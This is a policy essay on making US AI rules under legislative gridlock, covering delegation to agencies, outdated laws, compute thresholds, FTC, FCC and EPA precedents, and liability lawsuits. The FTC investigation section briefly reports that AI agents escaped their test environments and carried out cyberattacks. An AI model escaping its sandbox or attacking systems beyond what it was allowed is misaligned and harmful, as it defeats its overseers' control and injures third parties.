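Lawmakers who expect to be deadlocked later can delegate the job of updating laws in advance. Krehbiel's original theory of pivots assumed that a law's effects were fixed, but he later dropped that assumption in work with Steven Callander. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012; journal version 2014) sets out a two-period game. The median legislator proposes bills, and a pivot on each side must agree before a bill passes. An agency then carries out the law, using whatever discretion the legislature has given it.

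Lawmakers in this game care about the outcome, which equals the policy plus an outside shock. The shock is zero in the first period. In the second, it raises or lowers the outcome by a fixed amount with equal probability, and everyone sees its direction before acting. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one they want, so missing by ten points is four times as bad as missing by five.

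Suppose the pivots are senators 34 and 60, the law stands at 47, and the shock is 10 points. The table compares a fixed law with an agency that also wants 47 and can change the policy freely.

| | Fixed law at 47 | Agency aiming at 47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result in the first period | 47 | 47 |
| Result after an upward shock | 57 | 47 |
| Result after a downward shock | 37 | 47 |
| Expected total loss, senator 34 | 438 | 338 |
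| Expected total loss, senator 60 | 438 | 338 |

Both senators prefer the agency, although they could never agree on a different fixed law. Each dislikes the uncertainty enough to accept an agency that aims slightly farther from their own position than the existing law. If the lower pivot stands at l, the upper at r, the law at s and the shock is γ, they will both accept any agency whose aim lies between r − √((r − s)² + γ²/2) and l + √((s − l)² + γ²/2). In this example, that range is 45.2 to 48.8.

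The senators could instead promise each other to correct the law after the shock, but neither could trust the promise. If the result rose to 57, senator 60 would be happier than before and would block the correction. The same gridlock protects the agency once it has its powers, because senators who come to dislike its decisions can't find the votes to take those powers back. Callander gave a simpler example in *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* (Andrews, 2015). Politicians who disagree over whether the top tax rate should be 39% or 33% can still agree that its effects shouldn't swing with the economy.

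Callander and Krehbiel's optimism seems to conflict with Hacker's account, in which powerful groups want the law to drift. The difference comes mostly from what people know beforehand. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, a shock is as likely to help senator 34 as to hurt, so the agency works like insurance. But employers who opposed a higher minimum wage knew that rising prices would erode the existing one.

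If everyone in the example knows the shock will be downward, the deal becomes much worse for those who want a strong law. Senator 34 now expects a loss of only 178 from the fixed law, so will reject the agency that aims at 47. The two pivots can still agree on an agency that aims between about 41 and 43, but supporters of regulation would have to give up at least four of the ten points they would otherwise lose.

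AI laws probably resemble this second case more than the first. New systems tend to fall outside old definitions, so an opponent of regulation can expect a fixed law to weaken and has less reason to make concessions to guard against stricter rules later. But an old law can also become stricter by accident, for example if a threshold meant for a few giant models ends up covering ordinary ones. Companies worried about that might welcome an agency that could adjust the law.

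The model also assumes an agency with a mandate, but no federal agency has general authority over frontier AI models. Congress would have to create that authority by law, and the pivots could block it. The FRONTIER Act followed the model's logic by leaving most details to a new under secretary, but it still stalled. The model also leaves out courts, which can overturn an agency's decisions, and assumes the agency's aim never changes. A real agency's aim may change whenever a new president appoints its head, which would bring back some of the swings that lawmakers wanted to avoid.

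### Two old laws that now cover chatbots

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits government access to messages that companies hold. Under its text, investigators need a warrant to read an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant can be enough. Storage was expensive in 1986, and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. People now keep decades of email online, so the weaker rule came to cover most of it.

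A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email of any age, and the large providers have insisted on warrants since. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to write that rule into the Act, but the bill died in the Senate. Its opponents included the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civil agency that can't obtain warrants and worried about losing evidence. The commission also fits Hacker's description of a party that only needs to prevent an update.

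Chatbot conversations fit the 1986 Act's categories badly. The Act treats services that carry messages between people differently from services that store or process customers' data. A chatbot is more like the second kind, but the Act protects that data only if the provider has no permission to look at it for purposes other than storage or processing. If a company's terms let it train new models on conversations, the Act might not protect them. Investigators who sought a ChatGPT user's records from OpenAI in 2025 used a warrant, but where the Act doesn't apply, a user's privacy depends partly on company policy and on how courts read the Constitution.

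Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has drifted in the opposite direction, towards more liability for technology companies. It protects a website from being treated as the publisher of what somebody else wrote, but doesn't cover content that the company is responsible for creating, even "in part". A search engine that lists links is repeating other people's words, while a chatbot writes its own sentences. As search engines replace links with generated answers, less of what they show is clearly protected, though the text of the law has not changed.

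Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't protect generative AI. AI companies can argue that it does, because a model only rearranges material from its training data and the user's prompt. This argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page than when it invents an accusation against a real person. In the early lawsuits over chatbots, companies mostly relied on other defences, which suggests that they doubted this one.

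Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to state that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, and Cruz objected. If courts agree with Wyden and Cox that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI, the companies will need a new law to get its protection, and their critics will only have to block it.

### Computing thresholds in new laws

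Recent AI laws can drift too, and much faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses 10²⁶. Legislators chose to count operations because a company can estimate the total before it trains a model, but nobody can measure the model's abilities until later.

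Training is becoming more efficient, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls tenfold in 27 months. If a model needed 10²⁶ operations when California's governor signed the law in September 2025, an equally capable model would need 10²⁵ by the end of 2027, far below the state's threshold. The estimate is rough. Its plausible range is five to fourteen months per halving, so a tenfold fall could take between about one and a half and four years.

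A capable model can fall below the EU threshold. In January 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the model R1 was built on took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third of the threshold.

Companies also spend more on training each year, which causes the opposite problem. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by the middle of 2025, about two years after GPT-4 became the first. A threshold meant to pick out the few most powerful models thus comes to include many that are no longer exceptional, while missing some exceptional models trained with less computation. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the exceptional ones.

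The laws differ in who can update their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold unless the European Parliament or the national governments object, and it can also apply the strict duties to a model below the threshold because of the model's abilities. South Korea set its threshold in a government decree, which ministers can amend. California's law requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

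The FRONTIER Act would apparently let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Callander and Krehbiel's model offers one possible explanation. In the model, the legislator who drafts a bill often gains by restricting the agency in one direction, which tilts results in the drafter's favor but leaves some drift uncorrected and makes the law work less well for everyone. Alternatively, the sponsors may just have wanted to reassure small companies.

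## Can agencies and presidents make AI rules without new laws?

Agencies and presidents can make some AI rules under older laws, often within months. But a new president can undo most of them, and courts now strike down rules more readily when Congress hasn't clearly authorised them. American officials have tried to regulate online privacy, internet providers and greenhouse gases under older laws, with very different results.

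### Choosing a friendlier venue

Baumgartner and Jones's history of civilian nuclear power gives a good example of venue shifting. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission and a sympathetic joint committee of Congress ran nuclear policy, mainly treating it as a matter of energy and progress. Opponents took the issue to licensing hearings, courts and state utility regulators, where officials asked about safety and cost. Each success drew in more critics, and in 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee.

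Groups often choose venues less deliberately than this suggests. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied campaigns over Canadian forests and found that groups experiment with venues. They also choose venues that suit their organisation and identity, so a group of lawyers may sue where a group of scientists would approach an expert agency. Some groups change venues because they now understand the problem differently.

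*The “Mouse That Roared”* (Pralle, 2006) examined a campaign for Canadian towns to restrict garden pesticides. Groups try to move issues to venues they prefer and keep them out of venues they dislike, but moving an issue can backfire. An AI company worried about a strict law might welcome oversight by an agency with few powers. A campaigner who brings a weak lawsuit might end up with a ruling that blocks stronger ones.

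### Privacy rules by settlement

The United States has no general law on consumer privacy, but it has had a privacy regulator since the late 1990s. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to protect competition, took on the job using a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress added in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

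In the 1990s, internet companies hoped to avoid a privacy law by regulating themselves, so they began publishing policies on what they did with people's data. The FTC supported this, but threatened to push for legislation if companies didn't show more respect for privacy. About 2% of websites had a privacy notice in 1998. In 2000, 88% of a random sample had at least one statement about privacy, which is a somewhat looser measure. These policies gave the FTC something to enforce, because a company that broke its published promise had deceived its customers.

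The agency settled its first internet privacy case, against the web-hosting company GeoCities, in 1998, and it settled nearly all the later ones too. A company that settles promises to change and gives up its right to go to court, but doesn't have to admit wrongdoing. Of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, 86 led to 20-year orders. Lawyers for other companies study each order to learn what the agency will object to. Solove and Hartzog therefore compare the settlements to common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

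The system needed no new general law, but its penalties are weak. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under the 1938 ban, only for breaking an earlier order. Google paid $22.5 million for breaking one in 2012, which was a record at the time and equal to about five hours of its revenue. Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019, but Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove (2019), in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge*, still argued that the agency needed help from Congress.

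Settlements also leave the agency's view of the law largely untested. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* argues that a real common law, developed in contested court cases, would probably contain different rules from those in the settlements. When companies did fight, the results were mixed. One appeals court upheld the FTC's power over careless data security in 2015, but in 2018 another threw out an order that required the laboratory company LabMD to have a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what it had to do.

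General rules would be clearer, and a 1975 law lets the FTC write them. But according to Szoka (2014), Congress made the procedure much harder in 1980 after a confrontation with the agency, which then stopped using it. Enough members were unhappy with the FTC for Congress to restrict it, even though Congress had trouble passing a privacy law.

### Net neutrality, made and unmade

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or discriminate against lawful content. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has tried to require this under definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, when most home users connected by dial-up. The FCC can regulate broadband heavily if it is a "telecommunications service", but can do very little if it is an "information service". The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) traces the FCC's changes of position.

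| Year | What the FCC did | What the courts did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Wrote its first rules | Struck down most of them in 2014 |
| 2015 | Reclassified broadband and wrote stricter rules | Upheld them in 2016 |
| 2017 | Repealed the 2015 rules | Upheld most of the repeal in 2019 |
| 2024 | Restored the 2015 rules | Struck them down in January 2025 |

The same appeals court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal. It could do so under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, which told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Each new majority on the commission could therefore adopt its own reading.

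The timing of appointments also mattered. President Biden took office in 2021, but the FCC lacked the votes to restore the net neutrality rules until the Senate confirmed a new commissioner in September 2023, according to JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*. The commission restored them in April 2024. Two months later, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An appeals court then decided for itself that broadband is an information service, a ruling it said would "end the FCC's vacillations", and the restored rules never took effect.

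Net neutrality survived in several states, including California, Washington and New York. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, laws such as California's largely mirror the 2015 federal rules. Federal appeals courts have held that the FCC can't override state rules in an area it has no authority to regulate, so internet providers weakened their own defence against state rules when they persuaded the courts that the FCC lacked that authority.

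### Greenhouse gases

Environmental groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It also held that the agency couldn't refuse to act for reasons unrelated to the science. In December 2009 the EPA concluded in its "endangerment finding" that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It then set limits on car emissions. The House passed a broader climate bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

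The Obama administration then turned to power plants with its Clean Power Plan of 2015, which set targets on the assumption that utilities would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) ruled six to three that Congress hadn't clearly given the agency such power. The Court treated the gridlock that had encouraged the agency to act as a reason to stop it, with Chief Justice Roberts noting that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact" a programme of this kind.

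The ruling did less harm to the climate than either side might have expected, because cheap gas and renewables had already cut the industry's emissions to the plan's 2030 target by 2019.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and every greenhouse gas limit on vehicles. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the agency argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that limiting them is costly and futile. Twenty-four states sued in March, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed the case as pending in September.

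If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover these gases, a later administration couldn't restore the limits without a new law. Under Chevron, it could have tried a different reading of the act. But Harvard EELP points out that companies might then face more state limits and more public nuisance lawsuits over emissions. Even if the energy industry defeats federal regulation, it could have to defend itself in dozens of other venues.

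### Why some rules lasted

| Policy | Legal basis | Method | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online privacy | 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Settlements with individual companies | In use for 28 years |
| Net neutrality | 1996 definitions of communications services | Rules for a whole industry | No federal rules, some state laws |
| Car emissions | Clean Air Act and the 2009 finding | Rules for a whole industry | Repealed after about 16 years, lawsuits pending |
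| Clean Power Plan | A seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act | Plan for a whole industry | Never took effect |

The FTC's privacy work probably lasted because no company felt threatened enough to start a major legal fight. Companies often found it cheaper to sign an order than to challenge the agency, and they preferred being held to their own promises over facing a strict law. The commission also built up its authority gradually over many cases, so no single lawsuit could end it.

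The car limits had a stronger legal basis, since the Supreme Court had ruled that the Act covered greenhouse gases. That helped them survive several changes of government, although each administration could loosen or tighten them. But they all depended on one finding, which the EPA itself could repeal. The FCC's rules lacked this protection because they imposed duties on an entire industry under a disputed definition, and control of the commission changed with the presidency.

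These cases suggest that agencies can have a lasting effect without a new law if they ask for little, or if an existing law clearly covers the problem. Strict AI rules based on a vague old law would meet neither condition.

### What the courts now allow

Three Supreme Court decisions since 2022 make such rules riskier than they were when the FCC and EPA first acted.

*West Virginia v. EPA* established by name the major-questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over an issue of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The doctrine's exact scope is unclear, but an agency rule requiring a federal licence for frontier models would almost certainly trigger it, given the money involved and the attention Congress has paid to the subject. A company could also cite the failed AI bills of 2026 as evidence that Congress had considered such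 rules and declined to adopt them.

*Loper Bright* affects smaller questions too. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, even if the agency's reading is also reasonable. That makes policy more stable, but it leaves officials less room to apply old laws to new technology. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. If an AI law required an official to define "frontier model", that definition would be much easier to defend in court than one an agency drew from a 1938 law.

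In the third ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six to three in June 2026 that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. It overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without good cause. In a separate case that day, the Court kept such protections for the Federal Reserve's governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now doubtful.

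Slaughter therefore probably rules out an independent AI commission whose members a president couldn't remove. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, gridlocked lawmakers accept an agency because its aim stays fixed, and such a commission would have been the obvious way to keep the aim nearly fixed. Congress could instead require a supermajority of commissioners for each decision, which would give the minority party's members a veto but also bring gridlock into the agency.

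Congress could also take powers back from an agency it no longer trusts. But Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, expected a president to veto such a bill. Lawmakers who consider giving a president broad authority over AI should assume they won't be able to withdraw it.

### The 2023 executive order

An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can impose duties on private companies only if some law gives the president that power. Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial capacity for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests.

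Biden signed his executive order on AI less than eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and almost two years before the EU's duties for similar models applied. But the order didn't require companies to pass any test or let officials block a release, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have required regular reports from companies. Critics also doubted that a law about defence production let the government require such reports from software companies. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had settled that question.

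A president can also use orders to weaken rules, though Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws couldn't repeal those laws by itself. The 2023 order was weak mainly because it depended on who held office. Congress had neither endorsed it nor funded a programme that members would later want to defend.

Clearer legal authority can protect a rule from the courts, but it doesn't stop the next president from reversing it. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive technology, and the department used it in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, Biden's officials extended the controls to most of the world and to the weights of some frontier models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind the extension.

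### The FTC investigates AI companies

The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30. Technology leaders had signed their voluntary accord at the White House a day earlier, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

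In October the FTC sent each of the two companies a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. An FTC spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them.

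The investigation is the first serious test of Trump's claim that the government already has enough power over AI companies. The agency can obtain information that Congress has struggled to get, but whether it can use it to write safety rules depends on the 1938 ban.

Deception would be the easier charge. Frontier companies publish safety policies, much as websites published privacy policies in the 1990s. If a company promised to test every model for dangerous hacking skills and then released one untested, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions, which is difficult if few of them read it. Companies could also protect themselves by promising less. According to Solove and Hartzog, the FTC had almost nothing to enforce against a company that had no privacy policy and was not covered by a specific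 privacy law.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promises about it. If an AI agent breaks into a website and exposes its users' data, those users probably never chose the AI product and couldn't have avoided the harm. A federal appeals court has accepted that the agency can act against unfair practices "not yet contemplated by more specific laws". But the harm must be substantial and at least likely. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* notes that the agency has trouble proving injury even in ordinary privacy cases. A claim that a model might someday escape human control would be much harder to prove, and a company could argue that such a risk is a major question for Congress.

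If the case takes the usual course, it will end in settlements. A 20-year order with regular outside assessments would resemble part of what the FRONTIER Act would require, but it would bind only the companies that signed. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The Slaughter ruling makes the FTC's motives harder to judge, because the president can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to go after a company, or who insist on doing so. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the focus on its executives seemed to support this. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, and the agency says it will send demands to more organisations. The evidence is too thin to show that the White House singled out Anthropic.

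### Testing with the companies' consent

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and narrowed its work towards national security and competitiveness. Testing by agreement continued, but the compulsory reporting under the 2023 order ended when Trump revoked the order.

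The voluntary arrangement probably survived because companies gain expert help and a good relationship with the government, and officials learn about the models' abilities without fighting a lawsuit. But a company can refuse testing or give testers too little time, and the testers can't stop a release. In September 2026 Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted a law to guarantee it would continue, according to Roll Call. Trahan wanted to put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

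Companies have also given private evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

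Comparing AI evaluators to bank examiners is partly fair, because both work inside the company and see problems before the public does. METR's staff can publish their findings, whereas a bank examiner's report is normally confidential. But examiners work for the government, a bank can't send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. AI companies decide whether evaluators get access. A company in financial trouble or close behind a rival would have the strongest reason to restrict that access, just when outside scrutiny would be most needed.

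The FTC investigation could make these arrangements harder to maintain. The agency also plans to ask METR for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays a CBS News report. This information would give the agency expertise it probably lacks. But a company that expects its evaluators' notes to reach investigators may show the evaluators less.

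### Speed, expertise and weak authority

Existing powers are most useful for finding out what has happened. The FTC demanded testimony within a few months of opening its investigation, while the Senate's talks collapsed. Government testers and private evaluators can also change their methods when a new model appears, without a change in the law. Much of keeping up with AI consists of such adjustments, which a legislature would make badly even if its members agreed.

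Those powers are much weaker for preventing harm. No federal agency has clear authority to require a safety test before an AI system is released, and the FTC normally acts after a company has broken a promise or hurt somebody. This may be adequate for misleading advertisements or leaked data, because the agency can punish the company and others will learn from the case. It is poorly suited to catastrophic accidents, because officials may need to prevent the very first one.

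A new president's power to reverse a rule matters less if the rule would need rewriting every two years anyway. But AI companies plan models and data centres years ahead, and they are less likely to invest in safety practices that the next administration may drop. A law that requires testing but leaves the details to an agency would protect that investment better than a detailed executive order, though it would still need the support of pivotal legislators.

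## Can courts make AI rules through lawsuits?

A committee chair can ignore a bill for two years, but a judge eventually has to rule on a lawsuit unless the parties settle or drop it. Lawsuits can also change how companies behave long before any ruling.

### How liability works as regulation

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models a company that spends x on safety, where p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident and h is the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the cost of safety plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. A company that must pay h after every accident has the same expected total cost, so it will choose the same x without any official telling it to.

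This rule, which makes a company pay for any harm it causes, is called strict liability. American courts mostly reserve it for unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives. They normally apply negligence, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Courts have judged careless driving for a century, but few judges or jurors could say how much testing a frontier model needs. A company that meets the standard also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so negligence gives it no reason to build fewer risky models.

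Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) sets out four factors that determine whether liability or rules made in advance will work better. Liability works well if companies know more about the risk than officials do, and it saves money because courts act only after something goes wrong. It works badly if the company couldn't pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

AI companies usually know their models better than any regulator does, which is a reason to rely on liability. But victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns.

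### A company that can't pay

Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would save society $5 billion a year, ten times its cost. It would save the company only $50 million a year, so the company won't take it.

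The table shows how the company's decision depends on its assets.

| Company's assets | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Company's saving | Buys it for $500 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Indifferent |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

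Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it might do. This problem is worse for developers smaller than Google, whose parent company is worth well over $1 trillion. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed most of humanity, and few people would survive to sue.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses compulsory insurance as a remedy. A judgment-proof company won't buy enough cover voluntarily, but if it is required to, it has to pay for the risk of a remote disaster every year through its premium. In the example, full cover would cost at least $10 billion a year, or $5 billion if the company took the precaution. The company would then either take the precaution or, more likely, shut down, because it couldn't afford even the lower premium.

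No ordinary insurer could pay out $1 trillion either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) therefore suggests that frontier companies insure each other through a jointly owned fund, and that the rest of the industry cover what a bankrupt company can't pay. Judges can't impose such a scheme on companies that have harmed nobody, so it would probably need a law.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that it is generally best to use both, because regulators know too little about the risk to set perfect rules, and companies that may escape paying for the harm they cause take too little care. Congress has written no safety rules for frontier models, so for now liability has to work mostly on its own.

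### Tobacco

For forty years, cigarette companies paid nothing to the smokers who sued them, partly because juries thought people had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This claim avoided the earlier problem because the state had not chosen to smoke. Other states brought similar suits, and lawyers used them to obtain millions of pages of internal documents on nicotine and on marketing to young people.

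In 1997 the companies agreed to a national settlement worth $368.5 billion over 25 years, but parts of it needed an act of Congress. In June 1998 a Senate bill with tougher terms got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 needed. That November the four largest companies settled directly with 46 states in the Master Settlement Agreement. The other four states had already settled. The companies promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years and further payments for as long as they sold cigarettes. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded merchandise and paid appearances in films.

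Manufacturers immediately raised the price of a pack by 45 cents. The share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. Adult smoking fell more slowly, from about 24% in 1998 to 21% in 2004. These declines can't be attributed entirely to the settlement, because many states also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking indoors.

The companies found ways around the marketing limits. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, and most of it went to discounts that offset the higher prices. States spent only a few percent of the settlement money on preventing smoking. The payments also rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the states gained a financial interest in the industry they had sued.

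### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral that can cause a fatal cancer decades after someone inhales its fibres. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by the end of 2002, and that businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, while 31 cents went to defence costs and 27 cents to the claimants' lawyers and related expenses. In total, claimants received about $29 billion, or an average of $40,000 each.

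The money didn't go mainly to the sickest people. Claims for conditions other than cancer made up 90% of new cases, and some evidence suggested that most of these claimants could still carry out daily activities normally. At least 73 companies facing many claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. The trusts that took over their debts paid only a fraction of the agreed value of each claim, leaving less for people who would fall ill later.

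Judges couldn't repair the asbestos litigation system themselves. In 1999 the Supreme Court threw out a $1.5 billion settlement that would have covered as many as 186,000 potential claims against one company, according to Taylor's *Why Congress Should Fix The Asbestos Litigation Mess*. Justice Souter wrote that the mass of cases "calls for national legislation". Justice Ginsburg repeated those words in 2003, the third time the Court had urged Congress to act (Claims Journal, 2003).

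RAND counted at least 15 failed bills to reform asbestos litigation since the 1970s. In February 2006 the Senate considered a bill to replace the lawsuits with a $140 billion trust fund, but it won only 58 of the 60 votes it needed on a procedural motion. Senators had spent years arguing over who should pay into the fund and whether the money would last, so this was gridlock rather than neglect.

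### Does litigation lead to legislation?

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can almost never produce major social reform on their own, because they can't enforce their decisions without help from politicians. His best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Ten years later, only about 1% of black children in the South attended school with white children. The figure reached 91% by 1972–73, after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and federal officials threatened to withhold money from segregated schools.

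Other scholars think that measuring compliance with rulings misses the main benefit of a lawsuit. Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) studied campaigns to pay jobs done mostly by women the same as comparable jobs done mostly by men. Courts eventually turned against the legal argument, but activists had already used the cases to recruit members, attract news coverage and win raises from employers who feared being sued. Rosenberg had looked for similar indirect effects of *Brown*, for example in magazine coverage of civil rights, and found little sign of them.

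The tobacco lawsuits give some support to both sides. The state suits uncovered documents that helped turn the public against the industry, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. But that was fifteen years after Mississippi sued, and Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported the law. Asbestos fits Rosenberg's view better, since the Supreme Court repeatedly urged Congress to act and supporters still fell two votes short.

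Krehbiel's model helps explain the difference. Lawsuits change the status quo, but a bill can pass only if the pivotal legislators prefer it to what the courts have created. By 2009 the largest cigarette company saw advantages in federal regulation. Many asbestos defendants wanted Congress to end the lawsuits, but enough senators to block the bill thought the proposed fund was worse than leaving the cases in court.

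### Chatbots and people in distress

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The following May a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the speech question.

The number of product-liability suits over AI has grown quickly. Plaintiffs filed seven new ones against OpenAI in November 2025 alone, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California has combined many of the cases before one court.

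Courts in these cases can decide whether a chatbot is a product, like a car or a drill, and whether its maker should have foreseen the harm. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim replies that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

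A verdict against OpenAI would pressure every chatbot company to improve its safeguards for people in crisis, but it would do little to address whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Even the legal questions about crisis safeguards may remain unsettled, because *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nearly all injury cases end in dismissal or settlement and so set no precedent.

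### Copyright

Authors have won much larger sums than injured users because copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so authors don't have to prove how much they lost. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed that summer to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. That implies roughly 500,000 works, for which the legal minimum would have been about $375 million and the maximum about $75 billion.

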